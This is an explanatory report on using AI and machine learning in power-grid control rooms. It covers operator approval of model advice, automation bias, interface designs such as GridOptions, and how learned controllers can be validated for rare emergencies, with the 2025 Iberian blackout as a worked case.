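- Operators answer for the result. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an agent that its developers first trained for fully autonomous control and then turned into an assistant. They left the final decision to the operator "to preserve human control and accountability".
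- Operators can't question a model as they would a colleague. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a model's outputs can be "difficult or impossible" to explain.
- The model may never have met the present conditions. The same PJM staff argue that new situations call for human judgement, especially in an emergency.

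Accountability is partly a legal matter. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) cites the European Union's AI Act as requiring human oversight.

PJM's experience with load shedding involves all three reasons. During a violent windstorm in 2022, PJM ordered the utility American Electric Power to disconnect customers before another failure could start a cascade. PJM's tools and procedures mainly handle one contingency and one overloaded element at a time, but that day PJM faced 16 transmission outages and 10 contingencies. Researchers later developed a method that calculates how much load to shed and uses machine learning to propose which local circuits to disconnect. The method passed its tests, but PJM's staff still expected that an operator would have to verify each plan before PJM issued it.

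PJM kept some models out of service for practical reasons rather than lack of trust. It dropped a promising forecast of power exchanges with its neighbours because no one had time to maintain the model. It also decided to have people keep reading outage requests to spot new equipment about to be switched on, largely because each company's requests needed different preparation before a model could process them.

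Operators' own views are harder to find than their employers'. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes American operators as sceptical of new technology and insistent on extreme consistency. Many worked on line crews or ran naval reactors before joining the control room. This is a general description by researchers at the U.S. Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL).

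### How operators decide under pressure

The psychologist Gary Klein studied how firefighters make decisions under time pressure. Experienced firefighters recognised a familiar kind of situation and thought of one action that would suit it, rather than listing and comparing alternatives. They then imagined how the action would turn out, and if they foresaw a problem, they moved on to another. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

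Anderson and colleagues describe grid operators working in much the same way, except that they also have software to run the simulation. An operator notices cues on the screens, such as an alarm or a line with no flow, that bring to mind a pattern from earlier events. The operator then checks whether the pattern fits, because zero flow might mean that a breaker has opened or only that a meter has failed. Once satisfied, the operator imagines or simulates an action before taking it.

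Operators can usually predict the direction of an effect from experience. Any operator knows that switching in a capacitor raises the voltage nearby. Predicting the size of the effect is much harder when the grid is in an unusual condition, which is when operators most need a calculation.

Operators also depend on each other. Most control actions still involve talking to field crews or other control centres. The sender gives an instruction, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms that it is right. This catches misheard numbers and gives the receiver a chance to object. A colleague who wants to lower a power station's output can name the power line they are worried about, and the operator can ask what would happen if they waited ten minutes. If a model displays only "reduce output by 210 megawatts", the operator has nothing to match against a familiar pattern.

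### What a useful explanation contains

Suppose three lines normally carry power into a city and one is out for repair. The other two can carry 500 megawatts each, and each is carrying 350, or 70 per cent of its rating. If either fails, the last line has to carry 700 megawatts, or 140 per cent of its rating. A model recommends lowering the output of a distant power station by 210 megawatts, all of which would have travelled over these lines.

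| What the operator needs to know | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| Which constraint binds? | The rating of the second line, if the first one fails |
| What happens if nobody acts? | Nothing yet, but a failure would load the remaining line to 140 per cent |
| What would the action achieve? | The loading after a failure would drop to 98 per cent |
| How sure is the model? | Less than usual, because its training data contain few hours with the third line out |

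Machine learning researchers often explain a model with feature-importance scores, which estimate how much each input influenced the output. Here the scores might be 0.4 for the flow on the first line, 0.3 for the flow on the second and 0.1 for the voltage at a substation. These could help an engineer discover that the model relies on a faulty meter. But operators' questions are mostly about the grid, and the scores don't tell them that the danger is losing a line, or how much time is left.

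An operator can answer the first three questions in the table with an ordinary power-flow program, like those that checked the Chinese agents' proposals. The operator can therefore check that a suggestion works without understanding how the model found it, which weakens the objection that nobody can question a learned model. The check still depends on correct measurements, and it does not show whether a cheaper or safer action exists.

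*An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) reports that PNNL researchers trained an algorithm on data from North America's Eastern Interconnection and rated it 85 per cent reliable. If a tool that was right 85 per cent of the time gave an operator 20 suggestions in a shift, about three would be wrong, and the operator could not tell which three from the average. The researchers then asked human experts to judge the data. On average, the experts' confidence scores predicted behaviour of the algorithm that its own confidence scores missed. This supports human review, although the experts were taking part in research, not handling an emergency.

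An explanation must also be easy to pass on. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) says that control centres depend on teamwork and that an AI system should support communication between team members. A reason that one operator can repeat over the telephone is therefore more useful than a chart visible only at one desk.

### What happened when operators tried the tools

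Few experiments have tested these tools with working operators, and those were small. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) had a single participant, a research engineer with control-room experience. He worked in PNNL's simulated control room with an early prototype, a neural network that recommended a sequence of actions for handling a contingency. In trials of about ten minutes, he had to find the problem, choose a remedy and carry it out on the simulated grid. He faced each scenario once with the tool and once without it, on different days.

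The tool had no statistically significant effect on his performance, though he was slightly faster without it. His heart rate, which the researchers used as a sign of mental effort, suggested that the tool made the early part of the task a little harder. He often ignored its advice and preferred the operating manual and his own experience.

Some of his reasons were unrelated to explaining neural networks. The tool identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name, so he would have had to translate each recommendation before using it. Its suggestions also departed from normal operating practice. Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that making such a tool more transparent may not earn trust unless its advice also improves. One participant can't show how operators in general would react, but he found faults that the developers had missed.

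A Dutch tool called GridOptions did much better. TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, uses it to deal with congestion, meaning lines that would be overloaded. Operators can often relieve a line by changing the connections inside substations, which redirects the power and costs far less than paying power stations to change their output. But Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool* that there are too many combinations to search by hand. Twenty switches with two positions each give more than a million. GridOptions searches for good combinations and shows operators several strategies for the next 24 hours. Its search relies on optimisation, so it is weaker evidence of how operators view learned models than of how they view AI advice in general.

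Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it in the control room with all eight of the senior operators who used it. Each worked through 11 small tasks. Four completed all of them without help, and none failed a task. Three operators later did some broader tasks and rated the tool's workload and usability:

| Measure, out of 100 | Operators | Score |
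|---|---|---|
| Success at the tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI tools | 8 | 69 |
| Usability | 3 | 92 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |

The operators could use the tool, and they trusted it moderately. The usability and workload scores are less informative, because the researchers chose two of the three operators for their excellent results in the first round. A workload score of zero is probably also due to the test being quiet, with one operator at a time. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that a more stressful situation might have changed the results.

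More importantly, the test never gave the operators bad advice, so it shows that they could follow GridOptions to a solution, but not that they would have noticed a wrong one. The recordings contain a small hint that they might not have. Operators sometimes skipped the last two steps because they already knew the answer. In those steps, they would have opened a drawing of the substation and seen exactly which switches to move. Skipping them is sensible when the tool proposes a familiar manoeuvre, but it would be a poor habit if the tool proposed one that only looked familiar.

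### Does approval catch mistakes?

People tend to rely too much on advice from a machine that has usually been right. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can lead someone to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or to follow a bad recommendation despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simulated flight task, with and without an automated aid, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students without the aid missed about 3 per cent of the events that mattered. Those with a highly reliable aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though accurate instruments contradicted it. Trained operators would probably do better than students. Still, the comparison shows that people working with an automated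 aid do not contribute their full unaided ability.

Control-room evidence is less direct. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) found in an experiment that participants who trusted the AI more reacted faster. Participants who concentrated on following its recommendations had better situational awareness, meaning they knew more about what was going on, as did those who found the AI easier to understand. These are correlations, and attentive people may be better both at following advice and at knowing what is happening. A fast reaction is an advantage if the advice is right, but may be a sign of automation bias if it is wrong.

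Situational awareness has three parts: noticing what has changed, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. An operator who works out a remedy has to do all three, but one who approves the software's remedy can sometimes get by with just noticing the change, because the software has already interpreted the situation and predicted the outcome. This may not matter until the software fails and the operator has to take over. PJM's Rebecca Carroll had the same worry about automatic approval of dispatch solutions, but approval by habit could do similar damage even though a person still approves each solution.

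NERC warned in its 2024 white paper on machine learning that a human in the loop can be there in name only. This could easily happen in the control rooms that Kroposki (2025) describes in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, which receive 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Kroposki works at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, where researchers are developing an assistant that combines a language model with simulations of the grid. In an example from his presentation, the assistant responds to a run of alarms by prompting the operator for a yes or no on each of three actions: restarting a communications link, rerunning the power-flow calculation, and redispatching generation.

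Rerunning a calculation has no effect on the grid, whereas redispatching generation changes what power stations produce. If requests to approve these two actions look the same, an operator who has approved dozens of harmless reruns may approve a redispatch out of habit. Asking for approval only for actions that affect the grid could therefore protect it better than asking every time.

The value of approval also depends on how many mistakes the model makes. Suppose it makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 20 are wrong, and an operator catches half of the wrong ones but also rejects 5 per cent of the good ones. Approval then stops 10 mistakes and discards 49 good suggestions. That is worthwhile if a mistake could black out a city, but not if a mistake wastes a little fuel and a good suggestion prevents an overload. If the operator gets used to accepting almost everything and catches only one wrong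 suggestion in ten, approval stops just two mistakes.

A more accurate model makes its remaining errors harder for an operator to catch. If only two suggestions in 1,000 are wrong, an operator may go weeks without seeing one, and so gets little practice at recognising them. Those errors are also likely to be the difficult ones. And if a faulty meter misleads the model, the operator may be relying on the same reading and make the same error, as identical controllers in a remedial action scheme do.

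### The dispute over approval

One argument for approval is that operators often know things the model doesn't, and reviewing its suggestions gives them a last chance to use that knowledge. A repair crew may have called to say it needs another half hour on a line, or a plant's staff may have warned that a pump is vibrating. The model can't take this into account unless someone enters it into the software. Anderson and colleagues note that operators think of each piece of equipment as unique, with its own sounds and temperature, whereas engineers' models treat all components with the same rating alike.

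Approval can also keep operators in practice, as its supporters argue, but mainly when operators form their own view of the problem before seeing the model's answer. If they only read the answer and press a button, they get very little practice at the skill they will need if the model fails. PNNL's participant kept working things out for himself because he distrusted the tool, and a more trustworthy tool would have removed that incentive.

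Opponents of human approval stress the delay it causes. Even in the simulator, where one person played several roles and had no one else to persuade, dealing with a contingency took about ten minutes. A grid with rapidly changing wind and solar output may need many small corrections in that time. Software can also examine far more than a person can review. Kroposki says his laboratory's assistant could automate work such as examining 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes. At 1.8 seconds per scenario, an operator could at best approve a summary.

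Approval can also shift blame to operators without giving them real control. An operator who has two minutes to accept a plan covering ten contingencies cannot check it properly, but will still be held responsible for the decision. If the operator rejects a usually reliable recommendation and customers then lose power, investigators will ask why. Once a tool has a good reputation, accepting its advice is easier to defend than rejecting it, which strengthens the habit of accepting advice unchecked that approval is supposed to guard against.

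The two sides disagree most sharply about emergencies. PJM's staff want human judgement there because an emergency may be unlike anything in the training data. Kroposki lists "automation especially in emergency condition" among the functions of future control rooms, presumably because people are then short of time. An emergency can be unfamiliar, fast or both. Human judgement helps most when the event is unfamiliar but slow, such as the 2022 windstorm, and least when it is familiar but fast. When an event is both unfamiliar and fast, approval comes too late and the model may be wrong, so the grid must rely on the margin operators left beforehand.

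Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, take a middle position and call testing, validation and human oversight all "crucial". They interviewed staff from NERC, ERCOT, the California ISO and several utilities and suppliers, though the interviewees did not necessarily endorse the conclusions. Combining the three makes sense, because oversight is a weak substitute for testing if operators catch only some of the errors.

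### Designing approval that works

GridOptions is an attempt to make approval more than a yes-or-no question. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), the tool gives operators evidence for and against a range of options so that they use their own expertise rather than accepting or ignoring every suggestion. Researchers call this evaluative AI. The paper comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project whose partners include TenneT and France's RTE.

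There is a tension between this approach and the way that operators decide under pressure. If experts consider one action at a time, a screen with six alternatives may slow them down. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, offer a way around the problem. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, they asked senior and regional operators to think aloud as they worked. The operators' reasoning depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was, so the researchers designed a different kind of cooperation for each situation:

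| When | Uncertainty | What the operator does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | Low | Limits the search, for example to one region, and adopts a plan | Quickly finds a remedy within those limits |
| Later the same day | Medium | Weighs cost against risk and fixes parts of the plan | Recalculates the rest for a series of staged actions |
| The day before | High | Compares forecasts and looks for patterns | Tests plans for one forecast against another |

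In the real-time design, for instance, when a line fails unexpectedly, the operator tells the software to look at one region and finish in less than five minutes, then chooses a plan from the results. Because the operator sets these limits before seeing any results, blind acceptance should be less likely. Koster and colleagues have proposed these patterns and sketched an interface, but have not yet tested them with operators.

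*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) already included this kind of two-way exchange in RTE's idea for an assistant. RTE's researchers also want to replace the many separate screens in a control room with what they call hypervision, a single environment that brings each task to the right person at the right time. Fewer irrelevant alarms would leave operators more attention for important approvals.

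Stated confidence could direct that attention. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an earlier design in which an agent sends the operator an advance alarm when it has low confidence in its action. The alarm has to come early enough for the operator to respond. If an operator needs ten minutes to understand a contingency and act on it, an alarm two minutes ahead leaves a problem that neither the agent nor the operator can solve. The agent's confidence scores also have to identify likely failures, and PNNL's experts predicted failures that the algorithm's scores did not.

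The interface can also require more of the operator. AI4REALNET's framework includes displays that make people reflect or contribute before they get an answer, and others that show them patterns in their own decisions. The second kind might show an operator that they had accepted the last 200 suggestions in under five seconds each. Operators may dislike being watched in this way, and if a company used the figures to discipline them, they would probably wait longer before approving suggestions without reviewing them more carefully.

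Simulator training can address automation bias more directly. Instructors can plant wrong recommendations among good ones, freeze a measurement, or switch the tool off halfway through an event. Operators would practice spotting errors that they might otherwise meet once in several years, and the company could measure how many they catch. AI4REALNET has many of the parts for such a test. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, the project has defined 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, written software that imitates cyberattacks and equipment failures, and drawn up procedures for measuring operators' trust and workload.

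## Can a learned model be validated for events that almost never happen?

An instructor can plant mistakes in a simulator and count how many an operator catches. It is harder to find out how many mistakes a learned model will make on the real grid, because the emergencies that matter most are rare. A company could run the model for years without encountering one.

### What a clean record proves

If a control fails with probability p on each event, the chance that it handles n independent events without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When no failures have occurred in n events, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

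To show that a control fails less than once in 1,000 events, a company needs about 3,000 events in a row without a failure. The lines from the Jim Bridger power station have about 0.8 faults a week, so collecting 3,000 would take about 72 years. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 events, or 114 years. Most of the faults don't require the scheme to trip anything. If one in ten did, recording 3,000 correct trips would take about 720 years.

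Little on a grid stays the same for that long. Jim Bridger's owners installed three versions of their scheme in less than 40 years, and strictly speaking the count of faults handled starts again with each version. A learned model retrained every year would handle at most about 42 faults before the count restarted. Even if it handled them all correctly, that would show only that it fails less than about 7 per cent of the time.

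Companies can collect events faster if many of them use the same product. WECC counted 1,223 protection operations in the western interconnection in the last quarter of 2025, and at that rate 3,000 events would accumulate in about seven months. This approach works for a standard relay but less well for a model trained on one company's grid, because the next company would train a different model.

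A single site could test a learned model against a less demanding target. Western protection systems misoperated 4.55 per cent of the time in 2024, and about 65 events without a failure would show that a learned model does better. Jim Bridger would have that many in a year and a half. But the 2024 average includes many unnecessary trips that the grid can absorb. A failure rate of 4 per cent would be far too high for a scheme that keeps a whole power station from falling out of step.

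### How older schemes managed without the record

Companies trusted remedial action schemes without waiting 72 years because engineers could read the logic. Suppose a rule trips one generator if a line fails while carrying more than 1,600 megawatts. An engineer who tests the rule at 1,599 and 1,601 megawatts has good reason to expect it to trip the generator at 1,900 as well, because the rule contains no other condition. Separate studies of the grid show whether 1,600 is the right threshold.

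Tests of a learned model at 1,601 and 1,900 megawatts provide much less evidence about how it will respond at 1,750. Thousands of fitted numbers determine its response, and its form does not rule out a strange response between two values where it performed well.

Reading the logic doesn't catch every error. Incorrect settings caused 41 per cent of western misoperations in 2024, and a wrong entry can go unnoticed in a table of 256,000. Human operators don't have a long record with rare emergencies either. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that operators must stay competent at some high-impact tasks that they may never perform in their careers. It would be unreasonable to require a learned model to have a field record that neither people nor older schemes could supply. But its developers need some other reason to believe that good behaviour in tested cases will carry over to untested ones.

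| Substitute for a field record | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated contingencies | Few failures in the kinds of case simulated | Equipment that behaves differently from its model |
| Deliberately hard cases | Which attacks or conditions the model survives | How often such cases occur |
| Formal verification | A stated limit holds for every input in a stated range | Inputs outside the range, and limits that are wrong |
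| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Present conditions resemble the training data | New trouble that looks ordinary in the measurements |
| Open-loop trial | The commands look reasonable on live data | What the commands would have done to the grid |

### Simulated outages in New England

A simulator can produce thousands of faults, so testers don't have to wait for real ones. Shi and colleagues used simulation to test learned voltage control on ISO New England's model of its grid, which has about 21,000 buses (connection points). They merged buses separated only by circuit breakers, which reduced the model to about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches.

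They set out to answer several worries that grid operators have about learned agents:

| Worry | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The grid model contains errors | Train with line impedances wrong by up to 20 per cent, then test with correct ones, on grids of 14 and 200 buses | The agent still corrected voltages, though with somewhat higher losses in the lines |
| Lines are out of service | Disconnect ten heavily loaded lines on the 200-bus grid, and 20 selected sets of equipment in New England | The agent remained effective |
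| The outage is new to the agent | Ten further outages in New England, over 5,000 scenarios | The agent corrected every voltage violation in one step |

The agent therefore passed the tests of changed models and changed networks. If the 5,000 scenarios were independent samples of what the agent will face, the absence of failures would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 3/5,000, or 0.06 per cent. But the scenarios shared ten outages. If success depends mainly on which equipment is out of service, the sample size is closer to ten, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26 per cent.

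Even that figure is only a guide, because a bound on the failure rate requires random outages, and Shi and colleagues picked their ten for variety and difficulty. Their choice makes the test harder than ten random outages would. A grid with 3,400 branches has 3,400 possible single-branch outages and nearly 5.8 million pairs. ISO New England could at least simulate every single-branch outage, which would be much more persuasive than testing more load patterns on the same ten.

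Some scenarios may also have been easy. The scoring included a value for cases in which losing the line removed the voltage violation before the agent acted.

The tests of model error covered only one kind of mistake, such as a wrong impedance, which changes how much voltage drops along a line. An agent can often compensate for that. The tests did not cover errors that change the sequence of events, such as a power station disconnecting at a lower voltage than its documents state. The agent trained with a power-flow program, which calculates the state the grid settles into and doesn't show a chain of disconnections that unfolds over several seconds.

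### Competitions and hostile opponents

Random scenarios seldom include the worst cases, so researchers also design hard ones. The best-known examples come from the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, in which entrants tried to keep a simulated grid running. According to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), the competitions took place every year from 2019 to 2023. The first used a 14-bus grid, and the entrants' agents could only switch lines or change how equipment was connected inside substations.

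Later competitions added an opponent, a program that disconnects lines while the agent runs the grid. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that twelve versions of an agent, trained with a common reinforcement learning method and given different settings, completed no episodes against an opponent on a 14-bus grid. They survived about 5 per cent of the time steps on average. Each decision took two or three milliseconds, so the agents did not fail because they were slow. But a 14-bus grid has few alternative routes for power, and some attacks may have been impossible to survive. Judging the agents fairly would require knowing how long the best possible player could have lasted.

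The most successful entrants typically combined learned agents with experts' rules and a simulator that tested actions before the agent took them, according to *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025). Most of them also left the grid alone unless it was in danger. The runner-up in 2021 used an advanced expert system, in which people write the rules.

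Combining a learned agent with a simulator changes what a company has to validate. If the simulator tests the agent's five best suggestions and rejects the harmful ones, a bad suggestion does little harm. Safety then depends largely on the simulator, which engineers can compare with years of measurements. This approach looked easier in the competitions than it is in practice, because the simulator that checked actions used essentially the same equations as the program that represented the grid.

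Failures in these games are also useful data. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) collected about 40,000 data points from scenarios in which three agents had failed on the 2022 competition grid. They looked for patterns in the failures and compared five models for predicting the type of failure in advance. A grid company could use a similar analysis to decide where to test next.

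An agent's failure rate on hard cases isn't enough to work out its overall failure rate, which also depends on how often those cases occur. If an agent fails in 5 per cent of hard cases, they add 0.05 percentage points to its overall failure rate when one real event in 100 is that hard, but only 0.0005 points when one in 10,000 is. For events that almost never happen, nobody has a good estimate of that frequency.

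### Proving a limit for every input

In formal verification, an engineer specifies a range of inputs and a limit on the output, and software tries to prove that no input in the range can break the limit. A proof would cover the whole range without sampling.

Suppose a tiny neural network raises a voltage setting by this many kilovolts, where x is a measurement between −1 and 2, and max(0, x) means x or zero, whichever is larger:

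increase = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The engineer wants a proof that the increase never exceeds 1.5. Taken separately, the first term is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so the increase is at most 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the limit. The software therefore splits the range at x = 1, where the second term starts to grow. Below 1, the second term is zero and the increase is at most 1. Above 1, the increase is x − (x − 1), which is always 1. Both results are below 1.5, so the limit holds for every x, including those nobody tested.

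A larger network has more places to split. With 750 units of this kind, there are up to 2^750 combinations, so the software has to rule out nearly all of them in large groups.

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to neural networks that choose the cheapest generator settings under the full alternating-current equations. The test grids had 57 to 793 buses, and the largest neural network had 750 units in three layers. The paper describes this as the first complete verification of all the operating limits for neural networks for grids of this size.

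Verification in their sense means finding a ceiling on the worst violation, not proving that the networks never break a limit. The software might first prove that a generator's output never exceeds its limit by more than 10 megawatts, then try 5. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, it tries 7.5, and so on. Giraud and colleagues also used fast, approximate ceilings during training to improve the network's worst-case performance as well as its average performance.

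For the networks that set generators' output and voltage, this cut the upper bound on output violations by at least 55 per cent. The upper bound on voltage violations at generators fell to zero on the 118-bus grid and to no more than a tenth of the nominal voltage on the others. A tenth is 40 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt grid, and an operator could not accept a controller that might exceed its voltage limit by that much, although the true worst case may be smaller.

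In the 5,000 test cases for each grid, the violations were smaller than the ceilings. Either the tests missed the worst inputs or the ceilings are higher than necessary, and more random tests can't establish which.

The proof also covers a narrow set of conditions. It assumes that every customer's demand is between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal value, that demand is the model's only input, and that the grid's lines do not change. An outage changes the grid's equations, so it requires another proof. If a grid had 1,000 lines and each proof took an hour, one computer would need six weeks to cover every single-line outage and 57 years to cover every pair.

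Simplifying the physics makes it possible to verify models on larger grids. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) used a linear approximation of power flow to study how far a neural network's answers could be from the cheapest ones, on grids of up to 1,354 buses and with a six-hour time limit per problem. But this kind of linear model leaves out voltage and reactive power, so a proof based on it cannot rule out overvoltage.

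Tools for verifying neural networks are still improving, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the task "remains an open problem". Eleven teams took part in the competition in July 2026, and the tool that Giraud and colleagues had used came first. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150.

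The organisers also had to deal with rounding. A proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds at every step, so a result very close to a limit can fall on one side of it in the proof and on the other in practice. The 2026 rules gave entrants full points for a counterexample that missed the limit by up to 0.0001, but did not let them use it to disprove another team's result. A grid company could handle the same problem by setting its limit slightly lower than necessary.

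A controller also has to behave well over time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, explains how to use the winning tool to check a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from steady operation. If the controller always makes this measure shrink, the system has to settle. Such a proof would be valuable for a damping controller, but it needs equations for everything on the grid that responds, and owners have described some of that equipment incorrectly.

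### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A company can also try to detect when conditions are unlike a learned model's training data, and let a person or a simpler control take over. A detector might measure how far current readings are from the nearest training examples. If it flags 1 per cent of five-minute intervals, that is about three alarms a day. Nearly all of them will be harmless, so operators will be tempted to ignore the few that are not.

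Extreme weather often combines familiar conditions in unfamiliar ways. On 23 December 2022, at the start of the Christmas weekend, temperatures in PJM's area dropped very steeply during Winter Storm Elliott, and demand exceeded the forecast by several thousand megawatts. PJM had plenty of data on cold days and on holidays, but very little on such a rapid cold snap during a holiday. A detector that checked temperature and date separately could easily have flagged neither.

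Some researchers look for guarantees that still hold when conditions change. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) combines a fast estimate of each outage's effect with full alternating-current calculations, and certifies a rate of violations. The certificate applies only to the contingencies the company has chosen to monitor. It covers overloaded lines but not voltage, and excludes outages that split the grid, which made up about 5 per cent of cases on a 300-bus test grid.

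An open-loop trial uses real conditions instead of simulated ones, but a year at Jim Bridger contains only about 42 line faults. A model that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions in that time. Because one quiet interval is much like the next, a year without failures doesn't establish the upper bound of about 0.003 per cent on the failure rate that this count would suggest. A long trial is good at finding everyday problems such as late data. For rare events, a company learns more by replaying recordings of old disturbances, if it has any of the right kind.

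### What the Iberian data would have contained

The blackout of 28 April 2025 is a hard test for all these methods. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes it as the first in continental Europe to involve a cascade of generators disconnecting as voltage rose. A model trained on earlier European blackouts would have had no example of such a cascade in its training data.

The records did contain warnings. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes voltages in Spain that repeatedly exceeded their limits and frequently disconnected generators and customers. The review was paid for by two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, which have an interest in how blame is shared with the grid operator. If that description is right, the Spanish data would have included many high-voltage episodes, none of which ended in a blackout, and a model fitted to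 that data might well have learned to predict that such episodes pass.

Official incident labels would not have helped much. According to a section of the final report reprinted in the blog gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds, but the European classification counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The oscillations earlier that day did not violate any of the criteria. A developer who labelled training data by these criteria would have recorded a blackout with no voltage violation in Spain.

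The operators' actions helped cause the Iberian blackout. Power swings appeared at 12:03 and again at 12:19, and the Spanish and French operators damped them by following an agreed protocol. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), a lecture by a power engineer at Imperial College London, lists the steps, which included reconnecting ten 400-kilovolt lines and reducing exports to France. Both left the lines more lightly loaded, which raises voltage. Bialek calls the interaction between oscillations and voltage "overlooked". An agent trained on a score that included damping but not voltage would have been rewarded for taking the same steps.

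According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts starting at 12:32. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, and absorbing it holds voltage down. A plant that absorbed 20 megavars (the unit of reactive power) while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 at 50 megawatts. As absorption fell, voltage rose, and plants began to disconnect to protect themselves. Each disconnection removed that plant's remaining absorption, which pushed voltage higher still. The grid lost more than 2,500 megawatts of generation in about 78 seconds.

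A simulator could represent every one of these effects, and the expert panel later did so. Its simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, while heavier spinning machinery would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. But a simulator built before the blackout would have lacked several facts:

| What a simulator would probably have assumed | What the investigation found |
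|---|---|
| Plants stay connected up to the voltage that the rules require | Some disconnected at lower voltages, a few of them without any delay |
| Large conventional plants support voltage as required | Several met the requirement less than 75 per cent of the time |
| Demand changes smoothly | Net demand on local grids rose by about 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop solar panels switched off |
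| Every large change has a known cause | Another 208 megawatts of small wind and solar plants dropped out or cut output for unknown reasons |

Some of these gaps remain, and a model cannot be trained on disconnections that no one recorded. pv magazine reports that local grid companies had no production data for generators below one megawatt, which are mostly rooftop solar. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that several plant owners had no fault recordings and that some clocks were too inaccurate to establish the order of events.

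Engineers could still have looked for the problem without knowing the true settings. If they had varied the voltage at which each plant disconnects, say between 420 and 440 kilovolts, some of the simulated grids would probably have collapsed. This is the best argument for testing deliberately hard cases, though such testing depends on someone thinking that the settings might be wrong.

Formal verification could have given false comfort in Spain. The upper voltage limit there was 435 kilovolts, and plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Bialek notes that plants were already disconnecting while the transmission voltage was below 435. A controller correctly proven to keep voltage under the limit could therefore have kept it there while the cascade began.

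A detector might have done better, at least at raising an alarm. EPRI found that Spain had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling generators that day than on any other day of 2025. That morning, operators also carried out more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage. Both would have looked unusual compared with data from previous weeks, though an operator couldn't have worked out what to do from either. By 12:32 the oscillations had died down and voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts, so the last few minutes looked calmer than the hour before.

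Speed would have been another obstacle. Control-room security tools typically run every five or ten minutes, according to EPRI, and so do the learned voltage controllers in Jiangsu. The whole collapse took less than a minute and a half, so a controller that acted at 12:30 would not have acted again until after the blackout.

Automatic switching of shunt reactors, a much simpler control, might have helped. These devices absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, and Spain relied on people to connect them. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) estimates that about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest. The report recommends making this automatic. Engineers can design a rule that connects a reactor when voltage stays too high without having seen a similar blackout, because a reactor lowers voltage whatever raised it. The rule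 still needs careful tuning. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled voltage down, and a rule that responded to every swing would keep switching them in and out.

Another blackout of this kind came three weeks after the first, on 18 May 2025, when North Macedonia lost power after running its grid above the 420-kilovolt limit. ENTSO-E (2026) reports that the overvoltage tripped every transformer between the country's 400-kilovolt and 110-kilovolt networks. In early April, an estimate of the risk of an overvoltage blackout based on Europe's record would have been close to zero, but that record came from grids with more conventional power stations and less solar power than the ones that failed.

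## Who answers for a grid action that no operator approved?

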